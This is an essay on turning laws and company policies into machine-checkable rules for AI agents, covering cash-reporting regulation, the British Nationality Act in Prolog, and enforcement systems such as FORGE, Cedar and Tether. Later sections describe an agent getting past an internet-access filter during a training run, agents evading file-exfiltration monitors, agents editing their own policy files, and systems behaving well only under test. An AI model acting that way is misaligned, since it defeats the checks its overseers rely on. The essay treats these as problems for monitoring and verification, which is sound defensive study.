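Robodebt's averaging rule didn't match the Social Security Act, and the best time to notice such a mismatch is before the rule runs. Finding one takes work, because even a two-sentence provision can depend on definitions, exceptions and deadlines elsewhere in the law. One example is the duty of US financial institutions to report large cash transactions, which AgenticRei's payments policy is meant to encode.

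### Two sentences of banking law

eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a page from the US government's online edition of its regulations, prints the text of this duty, 31 CFR 1010.311. It has four parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Any financial institution except a casino |
| What it must do | File a report |
| When | A deposit, withdrawal, exchange, payment or transfer involves more than 10,000 dollars in currency |
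| Exception | The Postal Service, when customers are only buying postage or collectors' stamps |

As a rule, with F for the institution, T for the transaction and X for the amount of cash in dollars, this becomes:

institution(F) ∧ ¬casino(F) ∧ handles(F, T) ∧ cashAmount(T, X) ∧ X > 10,000 ∧ ¬exempt(F, T) → mustReport(F, T)

The next step is to find the definitions. Section 1010.311 doesn't define "transaction in currency". Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*, a compliance guide for banks, points to another section, which defines it as the physical transfer of currency from one person to another. Cheques and wire transfers therefore don't count. If a company applied the rule to all its payments instead of only its cash payments, it would report every wire transfer over 10,000 dollars.

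X isn't always the amount of a single transaction either. According to Wolters Kluwer, an institution has to treat several transactions on one business day as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash coming in or the cash going out totals more than 10,000 dollars. The engine therefore needs two daily totals for each person, and someone has to enter which transactions the institution knows are by or for the same person.

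Cross-references cause a different problem when they run only one way. In the Government Publishing Office's *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), section 1010.315 exempts financial institutions that aren't banks from reporting their cash transactions with a commercial bank. It refers to the reporting duty in section 1010.311, but 1010.311 doesn't refer back. The duty applies "except as otherwise provided in this section", which seems to limit the exceptions to the one about postage. A person or program that follows only the references in 1010.311 will therefore miss the exemption.

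The phrase "this section" is probably left over from an earlier arrangement of the rules. In the older version in FFIEC's *Money and Finance*, published by a joint body of US bank regulators, the duty, the daily totals and the exemptions for banks' customers were all paragraphs of one section. To find exceptions that have since moved, the encoder must search for every provision that refers to the duty. A policy graph makes this easy, because a program can follow its links in both directions.

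The two exceptions become rules of their own:

postalService(F) ∧ onlyForPostage(T) → exempt(F, T)

institution(F) ∧ ¬bank(F) ∧ otherParty(T, B) ∧ commercialBank(B) → exempt(F, T)

Exemptions override the duty because the duty applies only when no exemption does. If legislators add another exemption, the encoder can write another rule of this form without changing the main rule. In Rei, the encoder would instead write a dispensation and rank it above the duty.

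Each rule also needs a period of validity, like each version of a provision in de Martim's graph of legal texts, and a link to the version of the regulation it came from. A rule for the filing deadline, for example, should link to the version of eCFR's *Filing of reports* that gives the institution 15 days after the day of the transaction. One copy of the online edition showed that Title 31, which contains all these sections, was last amended on 6 May 2026, and a later copy showed 3 August. Most amendments to such a large body of regulations won't affect cash reports, but someone has to check whether each one does.

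### A citizenship law in Prolog

The best-known attempt to encode a whole statute began in the summer of 1983. Fariba Sadri, a student in the logic programming group at Imperial College London, spent two months translating about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that the result had about 500 rules, and that a 150-rule part of it ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. A user could ask whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen the following January, and then type "why" or "how" to see the reasoning, much as in MYCIN.

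The Act suited the experiment because it defines citizenship mainly through concrete facts, such as where someone was born, and was so new that case law didn't yet complicate it. The team also found fewer ambiguities than they had expected.

Early rules often turned out to be wrong once Sadri reached a later section. The Act's first clause makes a child born in the UK a citizen if the father or mother is a citizen or settled there. The first version of the rule treated "is a parent of" as a permanent fact. But under one later section, a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, and under another, children can become legitimate when their parents marry. So a man could become a father, in the Act's sense, years after the birth, and every rule that mentioned parents needed a date. Sergot and colleagues write that with hundreds of rules in place, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether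 such a change was easy.

They saw no alternative to this trial and error. A programmer can prove that a program matches its formal specification, but an encoded statute is itself the specification, and it can be compared only with a text in ordinary English. No later method of translation, by people or by language models, has removed this difficulty.

### The baby with unknown parents

One clause of the Act shows how an encoding can reverse the meaning of a law without looking wrong. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a citizen or settled person "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats "not P" as true whenever it fails to prove P, which programmers call "negation as failure". Sergot and colleagues work out what happens if both the exception and "the contrary" use this kind of "not":

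- The program tries to prove that the baby has a parent who qualifies. Nobody knows the parents, so it fails.
- It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
- It takes this as showing the contrary, so the baby doesn't become a citizen under the clause.

The Act is meant to do the opposite. If nobody knows the parents, nobody has shown that they don't qualify, and the baby is a citizen. The team counted the contrary as shown only when the program had information identifying both parents and showing that neither qualified. The program prompted the user for the parents' status instead of inferring it from missing data.

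Default deny also relies on negation as failure. Treating a missing treasury approval as no approval is sensible, because the person who wants to pay should have to produce one. For the abandoned baby, the law puts the burden of proof on the other side. Whoever encodes the rules must therefore decide, for each condition, who loses when a fact is unknown. That decision depends on the purpose of the provision and can't be derived from the syntax of the rule language.

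Running the rules also exposed a gap in the Act. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the child is a citizen no longer holds. The Act makes no provision for this, so its drafters seem not to have foreseen it. Finding such gaps before a law is passed could be useful, and officials who had helped draft the Act made a similar observation when they saw the program in January 1984.

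### "Good character" and vehicles in the park

The Act also uses terms it doesn't define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that these terms applied and stated the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The reader still has to answer the difficult question of whether he is.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why such questions can't all be settled in advance. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is uncertain whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is. General words have clear cases and borderline ones, and somebody has to decide the borderline ones, often by considering what the rule is for. Hart called this the "open texture" of law. A longer definition changes which cases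 are borderline but doesn't eliminate them, because the words in the definition have borderline cases too.

Philip Leith attacked the whole approach in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). He argued that a rule's meaning depends on how judges and lawyers interpret it, so a statute doesn't contain clear rules that can simply be translated. Sergot and colleagues had claimed only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. But Leith's point still limits what their success shows, because they had chosen an Act without case law. Once courts have interpreted a statute, a faithful encoding has to include their decisions.

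How much this matters for an agent depends on the rule's wording. In the cash rule, "more than $10,000" leaves little room for dispute, but whether the bank "knows" that two depositors are acting for the same person is much less clear if a cashier only suspects it. Whoever encodes the rule can keep the limit as an exact comparison and mark the bank's knowledge as a fact that a person or a model has to judge. The danger is in hiding the vagueness, for example with a rule that two deposits belong together if they arrive within an hour. The engine would then correctly apply a test that isn't in the law.

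### Exceptions to exceptions, and duties after a breach

Simple if-then rules, in which every condition is something that must be true, can't express "unless". The Nationality Act often states a general rule and lists the exceptions separately, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. Section 11 makes certain people citizens on the day the Act takes effect, then excludes some of them, then lets part of that group back in. The program handles this with an extra rule and two negations. With P for the ground of exclusion and Q for what cancels it, the rules are roughly:

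qualifies(X) ∧ ¬prevented(X) → citizen(X)

P(X) ∧ ¬Q(X) → prevented(X)

Negation as failure works well here, because a person should keep the benefit of the general rule unless a known exclusion applies. Finding the exceptions is harder. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) notes that people often have to write the norms by hand. Finding the reasons that suspend a norm or restore it may be even harder.

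Other duties arise only after somebody has broken a rule. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send customer data to an outside vendor, but requires the agent to notify the privacy officer if it does so anyway. It might seem natural to write the second norm in classical logic as

sent → O(notify)

where O means "it is obligatory that". But in classical logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. As long as the agent hasn't sent any data, "if sent, the agent must notify the officer" is true, but so is "if sent, the agent must publish the data". Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, therefore store each conditional duty as a separate item, written O(notify | sent), and derive the plain duty only once the condition holds:

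O(notify | sent) ∧ sent → O(notify)

A Datalog rule behaves in much the same way and avoids that mistake, since the engine derives the duty only when the store contains the fact "sent". But an engine that only returns "allow" or "block" cannot compare bad options. Once the agent has sent the data, every option violates at least one norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and choose the option with the smallest total weight of violations. If sending the data has a weight of 10 and failing to notify the officer has a weight of 4, an agent that has already sent the data does better to notify the officer (10) than to stay silent (14). Before the breach, the best option is not to send the data, with a total of 0. The weights are a policy decision too, and the company would need to justify them.

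AgenticRei's examples attach each duty to a permission. A duty that arises from a breach has no permission to attach to, so it needs its own rule. That rule also needs facts from outside the enforcement point. The enforcement point would have blocked the transfer if it had recognised it as forbidden, so the company will usually learn of the breach from another source.

### Checking a published payments policy

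The last of the five policies that Joshi and colleagues print, labelled P5, is meant to show AgenticRei's features working together. According to their description, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment without treasury approval, and any permitted transaction above the regulatory reporting threshold requires a cash report. The listing itself has these main parts:

| Part of the listing | Condition |
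|---|---|
| Ban on making a payment | The payment is high-value |
| Permission to make a payment, with the duty to file a cash report | The treasury has approved |
| Waiver of the report | Something is an "exempt person" |
| Default | Deny whatever no rule permits |

The policy's only permission requires treasury approval. No rule bans an ordinary 200-dollar payment without approval, but no rule permits it either, so the engine should return DEFAULT-DENY. Read literally, the policy stops the agent from making any payment the treasury hasn't approved, although the description restricts only high-value ones.

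The permission also lacks a condition on payment size. In the paper's earlier example about data exports, the corresponding permission has two conditions, a credential and a regulated dataset, while the payments version has only the credential. If the treasury approves a payment of 200 dollars, the permission applies, along with the duty to file a cash report.

That duty doesn't match 31 CFR 1010.311, which covers only currency and only amounts over 10,000 dollars. The listing tests neither. Here is what it yields for four payments, assuming that 60,000 dollars counts as high-value:

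| Payment | Expected result | Result as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars by wire, not approved | Allow | Deny by default |
| 200 dollars by wire, approved | Allow | Allow, file a cash report |
| 60,000 dollars by wire, not approved | Block | Block |
| 60,000 dollars by wire, approved | Allow | Allow, file a cash report |

A software agent will make most of its payments electronically, so for most of them the law requires no cash report at all.

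The waiver has a less obvious problem. It requires a variable to stand for an exempt person, but nothing in the listing connects that person to the payment. Depending on how the engine fills in the variable, the waiver might never apply, or one exempt customer in the graph might cancel the report for everyone. The 15-day deadline matches the regulation, but it appears only in a comment, so the software that tracks deadlines would have to get it from somewhere else.

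Joshi and colleagues offer the policy's financial ontology, like their medical one, only as an illustration. Rei can express all the missing conditions, so the mistakes don't reveal a weakness in the language. A few more lines would permit ordinary payments, limit the exception to large ones and tie the report to cash. But experts wrote this short example in a language that three of them designed, and the listing still differs from their own description of it. A compliance department that encodes hundreds of pages should expect many such mistakes.

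### Letting a language model write the rules

Language models can now do much of the drafting. QuadSentinel and ShieldAgent use one to turn policies into logic, and FORGE can translate written instructions into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues warn that there is no formal guarantee that the translation is correct. The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the source doesn't support, or misstate a condition.

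They recommend two checks before a company enforces the rules. The first is for coverage, meaning that at least one rule represents each requirement in the text, and it finds forgotten requirements. The second is for faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies each rule, and it finds invented rules.

Passing both the coverage and faithfulness checks doesn't prove that the rules are right. In the AgenticRei policy, the cash report has a rule, so it passes a coverage check, even though the rule applies to the wrong payments. A careful faithfulness check should find the missing conditions, but only if the reviewer compares each condition in the regulation with the rule and follows the regulation's definitions to other sections. Neither check would necessarily reveal that ordinary payments need a permission, because the description never says so outright. Proving the rules right would require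 a formal version of the source text to compare them with, and if the company had one, it wouldn't need the translation.

FORGE's airline policy has a gap of this kind. It requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but Palumbo and colleagues explain that the confirmation can come from any earlier point in the conversation and needn't concern the same reservation. Under this rule, a customer who agrees to change one booking has also agreed to cancel another. A quick review might miss the gap because the requirement has a rule and that rule has a source.

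Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, go further and let a model translate the policy when a conversation begins. Their system, AgentGuardUtil, checks an in-car voice assistant. One of the car's rules says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close all windows that are open more than 20%. The model turns this into five parts:

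| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Where to look | The tool that reads the window positions |
| What to compare | The position of each window |
| Comparison | Greater than |
| Limit | 20 |
| What to do | Close that window |

If the windows are at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, ordinary code works out that the assistant must close the first two and gives it the exact calls to make. The software stores the translation and reuses it until the policy's text changes. Only some rules become executable. If the software can't validate the arguments of the call a rule requires, that rule serves only as advice.

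This validation catches calls that the car can't carry out, but not calls that the policy doesn't require. If the model had written 30 instead of 20, the rule would still pass and the assistant would leave the driver's window open. A model still writes the rules that the code applies, even though Bouchekir and colleagues say that they moved the decisive checks into code that the model can't "hallucinate around".

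They entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks, each run three times, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Measure | AgentGuardUtil | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in a single run | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The last row matters most for a system that should follow its rules every time, and the lead in that row is only one task. AgentGuardUtil also used over four times as many tokens as the baseline and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to the assistant, which writes a different draft each time, while the checks do nothing when no executable rule covers the task.

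These scores measure how well the assistant did its job, not how accurately the model translated the policy. A task can succeed despite a wrong rule if it never involves that rule, and it can fail even when every rule is right. The FORGE tests on airline and retail tasks don't measure translation accuracy either, because they ran finished policies and mainly counted successful tasks. A direct test would have a model turn a regulation into rules, run those rules on cases that lawyers have already decided, and count the wrong verdicts.

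A company could skip the review only if such a test showed a very low error rate. A model that translated 99% of rules correctly would still get about five wrong in a statute with 500 rules, like the Nationality Act.

### What contradictions and test cases reveal

People can find some mistakes without rereading the law. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a program can search a Datalog policy for actions that one rule allows and another denies, for redundant rules, and for the conditions under which the policy would block a sensitive action. A search for contradictions would catch the half-finished change to the payments policy that classed the sixth payment of 9,000 dollars as both large and ordinary. But these analyses may be incomplete for policies with recursive rules.

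Searches for contradictions also can't find a rule that is consistent but wrong. In the AgenticRei policy's treatment of payments, the only contradiction is between the ban and the treasury exception, and it is intentional. A search would report that contradiction but miss the mistake that blocks a payment of 200 dollars. To find that mistake, someone has to write down a case and the result it should have.

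Good test cases lie close to the boundaries of a rule. For the cash-reporting duty, they might include these:

| Case | Correct result | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit of exactly 10,000 dollars | No report | "At least" instead of "more than" |
| Wire transfer of 50,000 dollars | No report | Missing definition of currency |
| Two cash deposits of 6,000 dollars on one day by the same customer | Report | Missing daily total |
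| Cash deposit of 6,000 dollars and cash withdrawal of 6,000 on one day | No report | Adding cash in to cash out |

Each test case takes a minute to write and a fraction of a second to run. The expected results have to come from someone who has read the regulation independently. If the model that wrote the rules also writes the tests, it may repeat its misreading in them, and the incorrect rules will pass.

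Tests only cover the cases that somebody thought of. Sergot and colleagues tested their 500 rules on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, which couldn't rule out errors in the rules those cases didn't use. A company can add to its test cases whenever an employee or customer successfully contests a verdict. When the law changes, the company can rerun all the cases, and a lawyer can check whether each changed verdict follows from the amendment.

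## What is guaranteed, and on what conditions

Researchers have proved a good deal about rule engines, and a mathematical proof, unlike a set of test cases, can cover every possible input. Most of these proofs concern how an engine draws conclusions, but an agent's actions also depend on the software around the engine and on the facts that software supplies.

### Soundness, completeness and termination

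A rule engine is sound if everything it derives follows from the rules and the stored facts. It is complete if it derives everything that follows from them, and it terminates if it always stops with an answer. When RDFox skips a statement that every person is either a child or an adult, it is still sound, but it may miss conclusions that depend on that statement, so it isn't complete for that ontology. If one of the missing conclusions is a ban, the engine could allow an action that the policy forbids.

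When rules use negation as failure, incompleteness can make an engine unsound. Suppose a rule denies any payment for which the engine can't derive an approval. If the engine fails to derive an approval that follows from the rules, it will derive a denial that the rules don't entail.

Some sets of rules that use "not" have no definite answer. Suppose one rule permits any payment that isn't forbidden, and another forbids any payment that isn't permitted. Both rules are satisfied whether a payment is permitted or forbidden. FORGE's version of Datalog excludes such loops by requiring "stratified" negation, where no relation may depend on its own negation, directly or through other rules. Palumbo and colleagues note that evaluation then gives exactly one result. Datalog's termination guarantee doesn't cover the classifiers and other outside functions that FORGE's rules can call. If one of them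 hangs, the engine can't return a verdict.

An engine that terminates may still take too long. If a rule has v variables and the graph has n names, there are at most nᵛ combinations to try in each round. The rule that chains "is a kind of" links has three variables, so doubling the number of names multiplies that limit by eight. For a fixed set of rules, the total time is at most polynomial in the number of stored facts, which is called polynomial data complexity. If the rules can grow too, v has no fixed limit and the worst case becomes exponential. This is rarely a problem for a company, because its individual rules stay short even though its facts change with every payment.

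Reasoning over ontologies can take much more computation. For OWL 2 DL, the most expressive version of OWL in which an engine can always reach an answer, the worst case is doubly exponential. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the standard, therefore defined three restricted profiles: OWL 2 EL for large class hierarchies such as medical vocabularies, OWL 2 QL for data in ordinary databases, and OWL 2 RL for rule engines. In all three, checking whether an item belongs to a class takes at most polynomial time, but ontology authors can express less. For example, they cannot state in any of the profiles that every person is either a child or an adult.

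These properties all concern the engine's inferences and don't guarantee how the agent behaves. Even with a sound, complete and fast engine, the agent could delete customer records because volume-12 has the wrong label or because the agent uses a command line that nobody monitors.

### From inference to conduct

A guarantee about conduct needs further conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues state for FORGE and which apply to any similar system. If the enforcement point intercepts every relevant action (which they call "complete mediation"), the facts it supplies are true and current ("faithful observation"), and the engine is correct, no action that the rules deny will run. For the guarantee to cover compliance with the law, the rules must also match their source, and even experts make mistakes when translating law into rules.

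The guarantee doesn't cover policies that let an agent tamper with the enforcement software. Suppose an agent is allowed to edit any file on the machine where the company stores its policy. It could raise the payment limit to $1,000,000 and then pay $60,000, and the engine would correctly allow both actions.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether legitimate actions get through, so an engine that denies everything satisfies it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore requires an enforcement mechanism to stop every run that breaks the policy without stopping any run that complies.

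### Actions that never reach the check

In the AgentDojo test, FORGE never checked the final replies that recommended a certain business. A company could route replies through the enforcement point too, but the rule would depend on what a reply recommends, and determining that usually requires a model.

FORGE also doesn't check some other channels, such as network connections that a tool's code opens directly. Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee for these channels, and each new one needs its own interception code.

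Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the general problem with the example of a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The policy works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of those may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent that tries one method after another may find one the developers missed. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot.

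### Facts that change after the check

A fact can stop being true between the engine's check and the agent's action. Suppose the agent proposes to pay supplier-7, and the engine confirms that the treasury has approved the supplier's bank account. A second later, somebody changes the account number in the supplier's record. The payment software then looks up the record and sends the money to the new account, which nobody has approved, even though the engine's check was correct when it ran.

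Programmers call this gap "time of check to time of use". The company can close it by having the enforcement point pass the account number it checked to the payment software, so the software doesn't look it up again. The company could also lock the record until the payment is complete.

FORGE has a related weakness, even though it waits for the engine's copy of the event graph to catch up. If a function that FORGE monitors starts several tasks at once, one of them may send a message before FORGE has recorded it. The engine may then miss the document that should have led it to block an email.

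### Facts that are missing

The effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule uses it. Here are two rules for payments:

payment(P) ∧ ¬approved(P) → deny(P)

payee(P, S) ∧ sanctioned(S) → deny(P)

Suppose a network fault keeps both the treasury's approvals and the sanctions list from reaching the engine. The approval rule fails safe by blocking a payment that the treasury did approve, which is inconvenient but loses no money. The sanctions rule fails open because the engine has no list to match, so a payment to a sanctioned supplier goes through if another rule permits ordinary payments.

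Under the closed-world assumption, the engine treats anything it can't derive as false. A missing approval counts as no approval, and a supplier missing from the sanctions list counts as not sanctioned. OWL makes the open-world assumption instead, under which a fact the engine can't derive is unknown.

The open-world assumption doesn't make the sanctions rule safe. If the engine can't determine whether a supplier is sanctioned, it can't derive a denial. It can't apply the approval rule either, because it can't establish that the payment is unapproved. Some other part of the system must decide what to do when the answer is unknown.

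Joshi and colleagues criticise Rego and Cedar for not supporting the open-world assumption, since an unlisted type of record stays unprotected until someone notices. But AgenticRei can't derive that an unlisted record is health data either. It relies on default deny, which is a closed-world rule because it treats a missing permission as a denial.

It is more useful to rewrite the sanctions rule so that a payment needs evidence in its favour:

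payee(P, S) ∧ ¬screenedToday(S) → deny(P)

Here the screening software adds a screenedToday fact only after it has compared the supplier with the current list and found no match. If the list doesn't arrive, no supplier gets the fact and the engine blocks every payment. The company loses a few hours of business but doesn't pay anyone on the list.

Cedar, which skips any ban that causes an error, has a less obvious version of the same problem. A ban causes an error if it refers to a value that the request lacks. Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use, can prevent this error. According to *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, the validator makes policy writers test whether an optional value is present before they use it. A ban might then forbid any payment that has an amount listed, if that amount is at least 50,000 dollars. If the amount is missing, the condition is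 false, so the ban still doesn't apply, and there is no longer an error to report. It would be safer to make the amount required and reject any request without one before it reaches the engine.

### What blocking can and cannot achieve

Some policies are beyond any enforcement point, even one with perfect facts. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program just before it breaks a policy. He proved that they can enforce only "safety properties", policies under which some bad thing never happens. With σ for a run of the program, σ[..i] for its first i steps and τ for any continuation, a policy is a safety property if

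σ breaks the policy → there is an i such that σ[..i]τ breaks it for every τ

In other words, every violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. A ban on unapproved payments meets the definition, because once the agent makes one, no later step undoes the breach. The result also covers systems like FORGE and AgenticRei, which refuse a single action and let the agent carry on. Schneider notes that allowing a monitor to notify the program instead of halting it doesn't widen the range of policies the monitor can enforce.

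If an agent must report a payment but has no deadline, a monitor can never detect a violation, because the agent could still send the report later. This duty is therefore not a safety property.

By contrast, a duty to report within 15 days, like the one for cash transactions, is a safety property, because once the deadline has passed without a report, no later report can meet it. But a monitor can't enforce it, because the violation happens when the deadline passes, and a monitor can't stop time from passing. Halting the agent on day 14 would only prevent it from sending the report.

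Schneider had noticed that deadlines are an exception, and Basin and colleagues worked out a general test. They separate actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation comes from an action it can prevent. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for a certain time after a system failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can block the logins. The same test gives these results for payments:

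| Rule | Safety property? | Enforceable by blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| No large payment without approval | Yes | Yes |
| Report every large payment eventually | No | No |
| Report every large payment within 15 days | Yes | No |
| No new large payment while a report is overdue | Yes | Yes |

The last row suggests how a company can handle duties. It can't force the agent to report, but it can block further payments until the agent does. Alternatively, the enforcement software could file the report itself. Basin and colleagues mention earlier work on monitors that can insert actions as well as block them. Even then, the report may arrive late if the authority's website is down.

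Schneider's result also helps explain why FORGE blocks some harmless emails. A secret file influenced an email if the email would have been different had the file been different. A monitor can't check this, because it records only what actually happened. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the secret.

### What Amazon proved about Cedar

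The engine's correctness is the easiest condition to support with proofs, since an engine is a program with a precise specification. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes how Amazon did this. The team wrote a simple version of Cedar's engine and validator in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of it. Besides the properties AWS advertises, the team proved that the engine always terminates, that it can safely ignore policies irrelevant to a request, and that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error.

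The proofs apply to the Lean version, which has about 1,700 lines. Customers run a faster version in Rust, which has about 15,700 lines. The team considered proving the Rust code correct but judged that the available tools weren't good enough. Instead, it runs both versions on millions of random policies and requests every day and looks for differences. These tests provide strong evidence that the two versions agree, but they don't prove it.

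Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing found 21 more. Eight of the 21 came from tests of the code that reads and prints policies, which has no Lean version. Errors in that code matter because even a correct engine could apply the wrong ban if the code misreads the policy. Another bug was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own.

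A Cedar policy that permits every payment satisfies all seven properties, because none of them concerns what a particular policy is for. To check whether a policy does what it is meant to do, Amazon built a second tool that translates policies into formulas and has a solver search for a counterexample. It can prove, for instance, that a rewritten policy allows exactly the same requests as the old one. A company could use the same method to check that its policy never permits a payment of 50,000 dollars without approval.

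*Cedar* reports that the translation is sound, complete and decidable, so the solver can always settle the question and any counterexample it finds is real. For counterexamples to be real, the translation has to account for Cedar's rule that two groups can't contain each other. Otherwise the solver could report violations that can never occur. The tool compares a policy only with another formal statement, so somebody still has to express "no payment of 50,000 dollars without approval" correctly as a formal statement.

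### Tether: proofs about sequences of actions

Cedar decides each request from its arguments and the stored data. That is of limited use when an agent runs a Python script, because the command doesn't show what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind and Google, gives an example with three commands. The agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the file again. A monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, although the two upload commands are identical.

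Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". It also keeps a label for every file. When the agent copies the inventory, the report inherits the inventory's label, "sensitive", so the policy blocks the second upload. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

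Sistla and colleagues proved two kinds of statement in Lean. Some hold for any Tether policy. For example, adding a permissive rule can't cancel an existing denial. The others are seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network, however many actions the agent takes. A company can compare a guarantee like this with its intentions much more easily than it can compare 24 rules. They used a language model to write such proofs, which is safe because Lean checks every step.

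The proofs start from abstract actions, so they depend on Tether correctly translating the operating system's calls into those actions. If Tether overlooked one of the many ways to copy a file in Linux, the copy of a secret file could keep the label "public", and the agent could upload it without violating any proved statement. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated sequences of file operations and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after three rounds of repairs. One of the gaps concerned hard links, which give a file a second name. The test had only ten tasks, so other gaps may remain.

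They also replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, they ran an open-source version of Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a language model reviews commands, on the same runs:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 4.7% |
| Automatic mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Automatic mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

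The 100% figure covers only runs in which Tether could observe and interpret every action. It excludes attacks that use background processes or databases, though stricter rules could block those channels entirely. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as quietly adding a flaw to code the agent may edit. By the team's count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. The team also refined its policy by testing drafts on benchmark traces, so Tether might do worse on new tasks.

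Some of the false alarms resulted from Tether's cautious design. When an agent searched the whole disk for a word, the search opened every file, including secret ones. Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents, so it treated them as used and blocked later actions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tether's guarantees concern files and network connections. Some researchers hope to prove similar statements about an AI system's effects on the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

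They argue that tests can't cover every situation, that some situations are too dangerous to try, and that a capable system might behave well only while it is being tested. A proof avoids these problems to the extent that the model is accurate. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof, since a small, trustworthy program can check it. Tether already relies on this when it accepts proofs from a language model.

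Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. He also argues that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model well enough, and that nobody can collect sufficiently complete data about their starting conditions. A hospital's rule engine can guarantee that an agent never orders more than a drug's maximum dose, but guaranteeing that the drug won't harm the patient would require a reliable model of that patient's body.

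Dalrymple and colleagues claim a guarantee only relative to the model, and they want the model to represent its own uncertainty. The verifier could then approve an action only if it is acceptable under every possibility the model leaves open. This answers the objection in principle, but the verifier may approve too few actions to be useful. Tether, which makes a similarly cautious assumption about data it can't follow, blocks about one harmless run in 20, even though it can observe every file an agent opens. Doctors know much less about how a particular patient will react to a drug, so a verifier that allowed for every plausible reaction might approve hardly any treatment.
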